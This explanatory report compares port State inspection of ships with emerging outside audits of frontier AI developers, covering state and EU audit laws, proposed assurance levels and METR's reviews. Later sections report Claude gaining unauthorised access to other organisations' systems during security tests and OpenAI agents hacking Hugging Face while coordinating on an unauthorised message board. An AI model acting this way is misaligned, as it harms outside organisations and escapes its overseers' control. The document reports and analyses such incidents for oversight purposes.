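An official can verify a certificate by asking the flag State or organization that issued it, and regional databases record the results of port inspections. Actual conditions on board are much harder to measure, and nobody measures them routinely. Doing so would mean comparing contracts with bank statements, surveying crews anonymously, and visiting a random sample of ships without warning.

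Crews may not have decent conditions even on a ship that complies with every rule. Helen Sampson, who directs Cardiff University's research centre on seafarers, has warned that crews can lack rest even when the ILO's Maritime Labour Convention is followed. One of her examples was the *NCL Salten*, which ran aground in Trondheim after its second officer fell asleep on watch. The ship had called at three ports in the previous 24 hours.

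### What a falling number of faults can mean

Port States publish the number of faults their officers find, but this number is an imperfect measure of conditions on board because it also depends on how many inspections they carry out. The Paris MoU's members recorded roughly 80,000 faults in 2008 and 41,000 in 2017, according to SWZ Maritime. Inspections also fell, from about 24,000 to 18,000, so faults per inspection fell by about a third, from 3.3 to 2.3.

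The figure may have fallen because ships improved, officers looked less closely, or crews became better at hiding problems. Improvement is plausible, because two changes should have pushed the figure up. From 2011 the members concentrated more on risky ships, and from 2013 they could also record breaches of the MLC. But by 2025 the figure was back to 3.1. The fleet probably didn't deteriorate that much in eight years, so changes in what officers looked for may explain some of both the fall and the rise.

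Officers' priorities affect the results. Mejia, Cariou and Wolff (2010), in *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections*, analysed 42,071 inspections around the Indian Ocean from 2002 to 2009. With the ship's age, type, flag and recognized organization held constant, a fault found in Australia was 9.4 percentage points more likely to concern safety and fire equipment than one found in the region's smaller inspecting countries, and 6.7 points less likely to concern the ship's structure or stability.

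A low count of recorded violations can be misleading. *A culture of adjustment*, a World Maritime University study (Baumler, De Klerk and colleagues, 2020), reports that the US Coast Guard recorded 10,812 faults on ships between 2018 and early August 2020. Only two concerned records of work and rest, and one concerned crew too tired for duty. Yet when the same university surveyed seafarers worldwide in 2022, 88.3 per cent said they exceeded the limits on working hours at least once a month. The two sets of figures cover different ships and years, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

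### Do inspections improve ships?

*On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, by Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, uses Swedish records from 1996 to 2001 to test whether ships had fewer faults after an inspection. Across 874 repeat inspections, officers reported 63 per cent fewer faults than at the previous inspection.

Some of this effect is surely real, since officers give the owner a list of faults and can detain a ship that hasn't corrected the serious ones. But 63 per cent may be too high. Officers tend to return sooner to ships with many faults, and some of those ships will have been inspected on an unusually bad day or by an unusually strict officer. Their next result would probably be better even if the owner did nothing. Owners may also have kept the worst ships away from Sweden after the first inspection, and crews learn which items officers check.

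Preventing accidents matters more than reducing faults, but it is harder to study because inspectors deliberately choose risky ships. *Analysis of the Maritime Inspection Regimes* (Knapp and Franses, 2006) found that frequent inspections were not necessarily associated with fewer accidents and could even be associated with more. This doesn't mean that inspections cause accidents, since the ships chosen for inspection were already riskier.

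One way around the problem is to compare similar ships. Knapp and Franses (2008), in *Econometric analysis to differentiate effects of various ship safety inspections*, started with 183,819 inspections of 25,836 ships, of which 3,956 had had an accident. They matched these with ships that had not, by type, age, country of the shipyard and other characteristics, and adjusted for events such as a change of flag or owner. Inspections reduced the probability of an accident most in South America, the Indian Ocean and Australia, and less in northern Europe, North America and the Caribbean. Detention and the time between inspections mostly had no significant effect. Knapp and Franses blame poor coordination, because a ship that several authorities have just inspected gains little from another inspection.

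Twin ships can still differ in ways a database doesn't record, such as how much the owner cares about maintenance. Every ship in the comparison had also been inspected, so the study cannot estimate what would happen without inspections.

A later study, *Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections* (Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij, 2011), combined records of more than half a million port arrivals with the insured value of ships, cargoes and liabilities. It estimated that a port inspection saved $70,000 to $190,000 on average across five types of ship. The median was $20,000 to $45,000, so a minority of inspections must account for much of the benefit. Savings were higher for older and larger ships.

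An inspection usually takes an officer a few hours, so even the median saving should comfortably exceed the cost. But the savings are estimates from a model, since nobody can observe an accident that an inspection prevented. The estimates also don't include the value of a crew's wages or sleep.

The same researchers have been more critical of how port States choose which ships to inspect. Heij, Bijwaard and Knapp (2011) studied over 400,000 arrivals and concluded that authorities could prevent considerably more accidents if they gave more weight to accident risk. In *Shipping inspections, detentions, and incidents*, Heij and Knapp (2019) found very little correlation between a ship's probability of detention and its probability of a serious incident. Detention rates are therefore a poor guide to which ships will have accidents. This isn't necessarily a failure, because a ship detained over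 unpaid wages may be seaworthy.

The largest study is *Predicting inspection outcomes and evaluating port state control targeting using random forests* (Knapp and van de Velden, 2024), which covers 790,000 inspections from 2013 to 2021. Of the ships that had serious or very serious incidents in 2020 and 2021, port States had inspected fewer than 30 per cent and detained only 2.5 per cent. The pandemic disrupted inspections in those years, and some of the 132,000 vessels in the data may rarely visit foreign ports, so the usual share of missed ships could be lower. Knapp and van de Velden tested more than 400 risk factors and recommend choosing ships for inspection by the best predictors, including size, age and recent faults.

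These studies suggest that port inspections probably reduce accidents, though by an uncertain amount. No port State appears to have assigned inspections at random, as researchers did with environmental audits in Gujarat. There is even less evidence about their effect on labour conditions, because neither accidents nor reported faults show whether a crew is paid and rested.

### False records of work and rest

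The MLC requires ships to keep a record of each seafarer's daily hours of work or rest. Inspectors rely on these records, but many are false.

Baumler and colleagues held 71 interviews with seafarers, port State officers, shipping companies and others. They asked about "adjustment" rather than falsification of records. A serving shipmaster interviewed the seafarers, who might otherwise have been reluctant to talk. All the seafarers who responded had adjusted records or seen others do so, and over 85 per cent of the other participants knew about the practice.

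Twenty seafarers are too few to represent an industry, but the university's survey two years later was much larger. *Quantifying an inconvenient truth* (Bhatia, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) analysed 6,304 responses. Among those who answered the question, 64.3 per cent said they sometimes adjusted their records after exceeding the limits, and 31.6 per cent said they never did. Most of the rest said that somebody else, such as a superior, changed the records.

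The respondents were volunteers, and overworked people may have been keener to respond. About three quarters were officers, and a charity linked to the ITF paid for the research. However, shipowners' associations helped to publicise the survey, and British research nearly twenty years earlier had found that a similar share, 37.3 per cent, never under-recorded their hours. Accident investigators also keep finding false records. In 2023, British investigators found that the crew of the *BBC Marmara* had systematically falsified their records to satisfy inspectors.

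On some ships, an honest record would almost inevitably show a breach. Two officers who share the watch typically each work six hours on and six hours off, or 84 hours a week. Where the flag State requires 77 hours of rest a week, this leaves seven hours for all other work, including paperwork, drills and cargo. The MLC also requires at least one unbroken rest period of six hours a day, and a few minutes' handover at each change of watch makes that impossible. As Bhatia and colleagues note, a study that France submitted to the IMO in 2015 found that ships on this schedule could not provide the required rest.

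### Why crews, owners and inspectors tolerate them

Crews have little to gain from accurate records. In the survey, 80.2 per cent agreed that people adjusted records to avoid findings at inspections, 75 per cent to avoid trouble with the company, and 31.1 per cent for money, such as a bonus. About two thirds said that when they reported excessive hours, the company questioned how the ship was managed. Nearly half said the company told them to change the record, and only 22.4 per cent said it sent more crew. One captain told Baumler and colleagues that with a clean form, "company, inspectors and seafarer and everyone is happy". Some seafarers also took pride in getting the job done however tired they were.

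Companies save money by not hiring more crew. Of the 20 seafarers interviewed, 18 believed that most managers knew about the crew shortage and its effect on the records. Some managers said they couldn't persuade the ship's owner to pay for more crew. A few recording programs prevent accurate entries. Participants described software that displayed an error if someone entered 13 hours of work, or wouldn't save a record unless it complied with the rules.

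False records make it harder to get more crew. A company representative explained that crews had to record their hours correctly to get extra colleagues, because otherwise they could not prove they needed them. This is true, but it means the people with the least job security have to take the first risk.

Inspectors have their own reasons for not examining rest records closely. At an initial inspection they normally look only at the watch schedule and the rest records, and they need clear grounds to go further. They have many other items to check and may face a claim if they delay a ship without good evidence. A thorough check of rest records can also keep the crew from resting. In an anonymous poll of 11 port State officers, nine said that false records were not easy to detect. One officer from a large developed country had searched five years of the country's ship detentions and found three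 that concerned work and rest.

Some inspectors may sympathise with the crew. A captain who had briefly worked as an inspector recalled finding inconsistent rest records on a ship but not reporting them, because he thought the problem was widespread.

Almost all ITF inspectors thought that officers could detect false records by comparing documents. If the fuel log shows the chief engineer supervising a delivery at 3 a.m., the rest record should not show him off duty. Baumler and colleagues recommend training officers to do this and treating a two-watch schedule as clear grounds for a detailed inspection. These measures would solve much of the detection problem, but seafarers wouldn't get more sleep unless owners hired more people or reduced the work. Three quarters of the seafarers in the later survey said their ship needed extra crew, and those who gave a number wanted about three more on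 average. MarineLink (2026) reports that another World Maritime University survey, of 4,372 seafarers, again found long hours and little opportunity for rest.

### Insurance for abandoned crews

False records can hide overwork for years, but an owner who abandons a crew is much harder to overlook. The 2014 amendments to the MLC, which took effect in January 2017, define abandonment and require insurance or other financial security against it. An owner abandons seafarers by failing to pay for their journey home, leaving them without necessary support, or otherwise cutting ties with them, which includes failing to pay their wages for at least two months.

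Seafarers can claim directly from the insurer. It must cover up to four months' outstanding wages, the journey home, and food, water, medical care and other essentials until they get there. The ship must display proof of the insurance on board, and an insurer that wants to end the policy early must give the flag State at least 30 days' notice.

The *Lady Mina*, a small cargo ship built in 1989, shows how this protection can fail. According to The Maritime Executive's *ITF Reports Shipowner Abandoned Seafarers in Las Palmas Due $68,000*, a crew member contacted the ITF in May 2026, after more than 13 months on board. The chief engineer had not been paid since January. Spanish authorities detained the ship, and the owner sent two men home with their wages but left six on board. The ITF said that the ship lacked required certificates and that its insurance papers appeared to be fraudulent.

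Even genuine insurance would not have covered all of the chief engineer's six months of unpaid wages, so the ITF was helping the crew get the ship arrested so that they could claim against the ship itself. Inspectors in Ghana had found 18 faults on it in February, including some in working and living conditions. The ship had also been in the ILO and IMO's joint database of abandonments since December 2024, when the ITF says the same owner left a crew unpaid in Algeria. Despite these warnings to the authorities, the owner was still able to operate the ship.

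Reported abandonments have risen sharply. The joint database recorded between 12 and 19 cases a year from 2011 to 2016, 55 in 2017 and 85 in 2020. The ITF's own count was 312 abandoned ships in 2024 and 410 in 2025, still well under 1 per cent of the merchant fleet.

The jump in 2017 probably reflects better reporting. Owners' behaviour is unlikely to have become three times worse in the year insurance became compulsory, but crews and unions now had a clear definition and an insurer who might pay. Better reporting is a weaker explanation for the later increase, because the definition and the insurance rule were already in place. The ITF, which reports many of the cases itself, may have become better at finding them. But the number of old ships with obscure owners and poorly run registries has also grown, so at least part of the increase is probably real.

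More detailed figures could help settle the question. If reporting had improved, crews should be coming forward sooner, with fewer months of unpaid wages. Judging the insurance itself would also require figures on how many abandoned crews had valid cover and how quickly insurers got them home. The insurance can limit the harm to a crew, but it does little to stop an owner who has run out of money from abandoning one.

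### Forged certificates

A forged certificate is easier to expose than a false rest record, because an officer can ask the supposed issuer whether the certificate is genuine, while only the crew and perhaps their managers know how long the crew actually rested. However, the contact details printed on a forged certificate may lead to the forgers, and those who run fake registries can confirm their own documents. Officers therefore need contact details from an independent source, such as the IMO.

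The Paris MoU's committee discussed fraudulent ship registrations and certificates in Glasgow in May 2026. Maritime Logistics Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) reports that the growing number of ships with such documents had prompted the committee to develop practical guidance for different kinds of suspected ships, so that members respond in the same way.

A shared response is useful because the normal detention procedure is designed for ships with a real flag State, and a ship with a forged registration has none. If an officer lets the ship go, it may sail on with false papers and worthless insurance. If the officer holds it, the crew may be stuck on board with an owner who has already shown he is willing to commit fraud. Guidance can list whom officers should contact, but somebody still has to pay the crew and send them home.

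### What inspectors catch and what they miss

Inspectors are best at finding physical faults. Anyone who walks through a ship can see a blocked fire exit, a broken toilet or a shortage of food, and another inspector can confirm the fault in the next port. Crews can clean up before an inspection, but they can't easily hide a corroded ladder or enlarge a cabin.

Unpaid wages are harder to find but leave evidence outside the shipowner's control, such as bank statements. On 23 April 2026, Australian inspectors boarded the *FPMC B Forever* in Newcastle and found that the crew had been underpaid by almost A$15,000, according to MarineLink. Australia banned the ship. *Myth and reality on human rights at sea* (Cui, Cao and Zhang, 2025) concludes that seafarers' rights "exist primarily on paper" and depend on employers' goodwill. That describes hours of rest on many ships quite well, but cases like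 this one suggest it is too sweeping for wages in ports where officers check payments.

Inspectors are worst at finding excessive working hours, partly because authorities give this problem low priority. Crews also falsify oil record books, in which they must record how they handle oil, and some governments punish this severely. The US Coast Guard recorded two faults in rest records and, over the same period, 77 in oil record books, for which it detained 20 ships. Officers can evidently question a ship's paperwork when their government wants them to.

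The ETF, which represents Europe's transport unions, wants inspectors to be better trained on hours of rest and unpaid wages. It argues that a ship's declaration of compliance cannot replace a rigorous inspection. Training should help inspectors compare records and trace payments, but it would do less for crews who fear losing their next contract if they talk to inspectors.

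## How outsiders check AI companies

Outside checks on AI companies are much newer than ship inspections, and most still depend on the company's consent. While a shipowner cannot refuse a port State's officer, a developer of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the time) can usually decide which outsiders examine its systems, what they see and how much they may publish.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimated that specialised nonprofits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff assessing frontier AI. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had more than 100 technical staff. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews companies' claims about risk, had between 21 and 50 staff. Assessors mostly work under contracts negotiated with each company. Several US states and the EU are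 now making rules about who may carry out assessments and when a company must accept one.

### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026 California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 lets the state approve "independent verification organizations", which are private bodies or universities that assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. The state's Government Operations Agency runs both schemes.

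SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide what applicants must submit, set the criteria for approval, and write procedures for suspending or removing an organization. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, gives that date as the deadline for certifying the organizations, but the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) sets no deadline for approving them.

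The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, explain its methods, employ enough experts and stay independent of the company it assesses. The company may pay the assessor at market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. A fee rule like this would not have prevented the false pollution readings in Gujarat, which auditors reported so that the plants would hire them again.

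Approval of an organization gives a developer very little. The state doesn't endorse any AI system, and no developer has to hire an approved organization. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court may take into account that an audit followed a standard identified under the law, but the audit does not settle the case. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that, under an earlier version of the bill, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Legislators dropped that presumption, which would have worked rather like the prima facie evidence that a maritime labour certificate provides in port.

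From 1 January 2029, California's AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or carrying out a "covered" AI audit without registering. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an audit of whether a company follows its framework should be covered. A test of what a model can do may well not be covered if it has no link to a legal duty.

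Registered auditors may not audit their own work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They may not assign anyone to an audit who had a significant role in the audited work as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit.

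The audit report must describe any faults, the limits of the audit and any important gaps in the auditor's access. But the auditor gives it to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. On a ship, by contrast, the labour inspection report goes on the notice board, where the crew can read it.

### Illinois, Virginia and the White House

Illinois has gone further than California by making audits compulsory. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, by Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, adds that the Act has rules on auditors' access and on keeping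 and publishing the results. Virginia has only asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for auditors, so its legislators may consider a bill in early 2027. Illinois has required audits before it, California or Virginia has finished deciding who is qualified to do them.

The federal government has relied on promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they agreed on in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review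 compliance.

The commitments are voluntary, and the companies set no date for finishing the audits. A company could keep its promise on auditors by signing a contract on 31 December and agreeing on the audit's scope later. Still, the accord covers companies that have differed widely in how much outside assessment they accept. Brundage and colleagues described Meta and xAI (now part of SpaceX) as less consistent about accepting it than OpenAI and Anthropic.

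### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, divides the work of checking compliance among developers, private inspectors and a public authority. For most "high-risk" uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, the developer checks its own quality management system and technical documentation against the Act and signs a declaration that the system conforms.

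Notified bodies, usually private firms that a national authority has approved, check two smaller groups of AI systems. The first is certain biometric systems, mainly those whose developer has not fully applied recognised European standards. The second is AI in products, such as many medical devices, that already need an outside check under other EU laws. The developer normally chooses and pays the notified body. Certificates last up to four years for biometric systems and up to five for AI in products, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment.

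These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and the Council agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees frontier models under the EU's AI Act. Their developers have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, and those with the most capable models must test them and reduce serious risks. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August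 2027 to make those models comply.

Frontier models don't need a notified body's approval before release. Stan reports that in June 2026 the EU appointed 60 independent experts who can alert the AI Office to dangerous models. A voluntary code of practice also commits its signatories to outside evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed it when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

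### Four levels of assurance

Laws that require audits need a way to describe how thorough an audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for this purpose. They are concerned about "abstraction errors", in which an accurate finding about one system misleads people about the company. For example, a developer may run a carefully controlled public chatbot while its staff use a more capable internal model with fewer restrictions. An audit of the chatbot would reveal little about the internal model, just as an inspection of one ship reveals little about the rest of the owner's fleet.

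At level 1, limited assurance, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system. They send requests to the model through its API, the interface that other software uses, and can compare several versions and switch off the filters that block dangerous answers. The company also gives them a little internal information, and they take most of its statements on trust. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but may miss abilities that take more skill to elicit and any system the company hasn't mentioned.

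Level 2, moderate assurance, takes months and covers the company as well as the model. Auditors get partial access to the model's internal workings, samples of training logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and minutes of safety decisions. They interview staff in several departments, repeat some of the company's tests, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This should expose careless work and selective reporting of good results. But auditors at this level still assume that the company isn't deceiving them, so they might miss the equivalent of a ship's falsified rest records.

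At level 3, high assurance, the lead auditor stays for several years with full access to every model and the authority to examine any decision. Software continuously monitors the company's models and computing power. Auditors should then detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs, unless someone has tampered with the monitoring.

Level 4, very high assurance, is for companies that have large resources and might do everything they can to cheat. It requires several independent teams, logs that reveal tampering, physical checks of computer chips, unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need this level to verify an agreement on AI safety.

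They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at level 1 and $1 million or more at level 2, and that levels 3 and 4 cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and want the leading developers to move to level 2 soon.

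Money is a small obstacle, since training a frontier model costs far more than any of these audits. The shortage of qualified people is more serious. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that would carry out the audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the proposal. But they openly acknowledge its limits, including that nobody can yet deliver the highest level.

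An AI audit result also goes out of date faster than a ship inspection. A developer can change a model's instructions, filters or tools within days, so Brundage and colleagues want each audit conclusion to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions change. A maritime labour certificate similarly lapses when the ship changes flag, but that happens much less often.

### When the company pays its auditor

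Charitable donors and the AI companies fund most assessment organisations today. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for a company's contracts may approve it without proper scrutiny, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They think banning fees that depend on the result, as SB 813 does, is not enough, because the auditor still wants the next contract. At level 3, they would require someone other than the company to pay the auditor.

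They list insurers, a fund run by a regulator, an industry-wide levy and large customers as alternative sources of money. They find payment by insurers or regulators the most promising, but don't recommend any model yet because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. They wanted progress on the question by the end of 2026. An insurer has good reason to want an accurate audit of the risks it covers, but less reason to care about a catastrophe so large that its policy would pay only a fraction of the damage.

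Financial auditors often have to limit each client to 10 or 15 per cent of their fees. This safeguard may not suit frontier AI, because there are so few frontier developers that a specialist auditor could hardly stay within the limit without taking on other kinds of work.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's reviews of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, show what outside assessors can learn with different degrees of access. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, was unlikely. It claimed, among other things, that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe misalignment across many situations was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment existed, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely"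 that its defences would limit the harm.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public version. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions. The reviewers did not change their conclusions during the publication process.

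The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July 2026. They thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

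This reasoning makes the favourable conclusion temporary. If models are safe because of what they can't do, the finding is weak evidence that the next, more capable model will be safe. The review also falls short of level 1 in one respect, because the reviewers read the company's account of its tests but didn't run their own.

METR soon had much better access. In mid-October Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk-assessment team, along with company computers and office space. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic would have no veto over the risk analysis they published.

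METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, covers the danger that AI might speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but thought those models might have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

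Better access did not make the evidence easier for outsiders to check. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is plausible for research of this kind. METR was allowed to tell readers that redactions had affected important evidence, but the public still has to take more on trust from the better-informed review than from the October review, which Anthropic did not redact.

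Even preparing for an outside check can reveal problems. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did), Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff assembling transcripts for METR in August noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

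### An inquiry on OpenAI's credits

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. The agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate the attack. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits, investigate the agents' behaviour at its offices for six days in total.

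METR (2026) accepted no payment but used free API credits from OpenAI, which it valued at roughly $400,000, about the cost of a level 1 audit. The investigators used the credits to analyse a very large volume of records with an OpenAI model. Stan points out that this model came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. It could have shared some of the attackers' blind spots, although the investigators could also read transcripts themselves.

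OpenAI's control over access was probably a bigger threat to independence than the credits, which METR could use only for the investigation and made no profit from. The company set the dates the investigators could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's planned remedies. OpenAI could also redact the report, although METR stated that it had noted every redaction important to its conclusions.

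Some critics do not consider such an inquiry independent, because a company that dislikes the result can choose not to invite the investigators back. The investigators valued the access. Redwood Research reports that OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and that its staff answered questions during a busy period. Both views are reasonable. The inquiry gave the public a second account of how the agents had behaved, but it could not establish whether OpenAI had handled the incident well.

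### Staff who report risks

Staff at an AI company can know about a skipped test or an undisclosed model long before any auditor does. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier developers from punishing covered employees for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies to reports made to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep the person who used it informed about the investigation.

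SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover contractors. An engineer on another team who finds a problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. AB 1405 forbids registered auditors to punish their own employees for reporting that the auditor has broken that law, but it does not protect staff at the company being audited.

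The EU's whistleblower directive protects a wider group. Since 2 August 2026 it has covered people who learn of a breach of the AI Act through their work and report it, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. They can report within the company or to an authority, and the AI Office has an anonymous reporting tool.

Members of the public have fewer options. California lets anyone report a critical safety incident to its emergency services office, but the law defines such incidents narrowly. The state will also let people report misconduct by registered auditors. In the EU, anyone can complain to a national authority about a breach of the AI Act, but only companies that build products on a general-purpose model have a formal right to complain about it to the AI Office.

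People who label training data for outsourcing firms in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines are among the least protected. They may see harmful material or careless practices, but they don't work for the developer and often live far from any authority that regulates it. By contrast, a sailor on the *Marit*, the Liberian-flagged bulk carrier, can complain to an officer in the next port, who must investigate.

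### Conditions, management systems and plans in AI audits

A maritime labour certificate combines a finding about past conditions with a check on the shipowner's plans and management system. Outside checks on AI companies cover these three things very unevenly:

| Scheme | What an outsider certifies or checks |
|---|---|
| SB 813 | The assessor's competence and independence; the state certifies nothing about the AI |
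| Audits covered by AB 1405 | The company's management system |
| Illinois's annual audits | Probably the management system, measured against the developer's own plan |
| White House accord | Not yet defined |
| EU self-assessment | Nothing; the developer declares its own system and documents to be in order |
| EU notified bodies | The management system, and the product's condition as documented or tested |
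| AI Office evaluations | The condition of a model, without a certificate |
| Assurance level 1 | The condition of one AI system |
| Assurance levels 2 to 4 | Conditions and the management system across more and more of the company |
| METR's October review | The company's written argument about the condition of its models |

US state laws rely heavily on plans that AI developers write themselves. Shipowners also write their own plans under the Maritime Labour Convention, but those plans must show how the ship will meet the flag State's rules. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover certain subjects but largely lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a company had fully followed a weak framework.

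### Should audits be compulsory?

Software companies have argued against moving quickly on AI audits. BSA, a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed California's SB 813 even after amendments in August removed a planned state commission and state safety standards (BSA, 2026). It argued that the state was approving auditors before deciding which uses of AI needed an audit, and that it should build on international standards. BSA also feared that companies would feel pressed to buy "voluntary" audits because courts could take them into account. It prefers that developers run their own risk-management programmes and impact assessments.

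BSA's most persuasive criticism concerns the auditors' qualifications. SB 813 does not require applicants to have carried out any AI assessments, whereas organizations that inspect ships must show suitable experience. But BSA's alternative leaves companies to judge themselves, which is the problem outside audits are supposed to solve. OpenAI has since agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor, so at least one BSA member accepts that some outside checking is useful.

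Many civil society groups want outside audits. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic funder, supported both California bills. The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which risk their reputations, and cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal. That example also supports the sceptics, since Andersen had approved Enron's accounts despite having a reputation to lose.

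*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), by the digital rights organisation CDT, is more cautious. It argues that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more kinds of expertise, but that it is "notoriously difficult" to design tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. METR's doubts about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk support that caution. A law requiring companies to admit auditors would not make unreliable tests work.

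*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says governments face a dilemma because acting too early may entrench ineffective rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report favours laws like California's SB 53, which make companies disclose evidence that public bodies can verify and use to write better rules. This works only if someone has the access and skill to verify the evidence, and the report says California must strengthen its capacity to assess AI.

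Compulsory audits would address the strongest objection to the present system, which is that a developer can keep all auditors out after an unfavourable report. But a developer that still chose its own auditor could replace a strict one with a lenient one. A sudden mandate could also create more work than qualified auditors can handle. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". Brundage and colleagues believe assessors could probably meet broad demand for the lower assurance levels, but warn that badly chosen requirements could encourage auditors to churn out poor work.

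## Whether ship inspection is a model for international AI rules

California, Illinois and the EU can regulate only companies within their jurisdiction, but people in almost any country can use a model trained elsewhere under weaker rules. Countries faced a similar problem with foreign ships, and some researchers want a similar solution for AI.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or models. They call this jurisdictional certification. It would work as follows:

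1. A group of States founds the organization, which develops minimum standards together with national regulators.
2. Each State writes the standards into its own law and sets up a regulator.
3. The organization checks whether the law matches the standards and whether the regulator can enforce it. If both are true, it certifies the country.
4. Certified States bar imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They may also refuse to export specialised chips to those countries.
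5. In the stricter version of the plan, a State must put these trade restrictions into its own law to be certified at all.

The fourth step is conditional market access. The fifth is meant to keep States from leaving the burden of punishing an offender to others, a common problem with sanctions. Under it, a State that kept trading with uncertified countries would risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this stricter version could also collapse, because if one large market left, others might follow.

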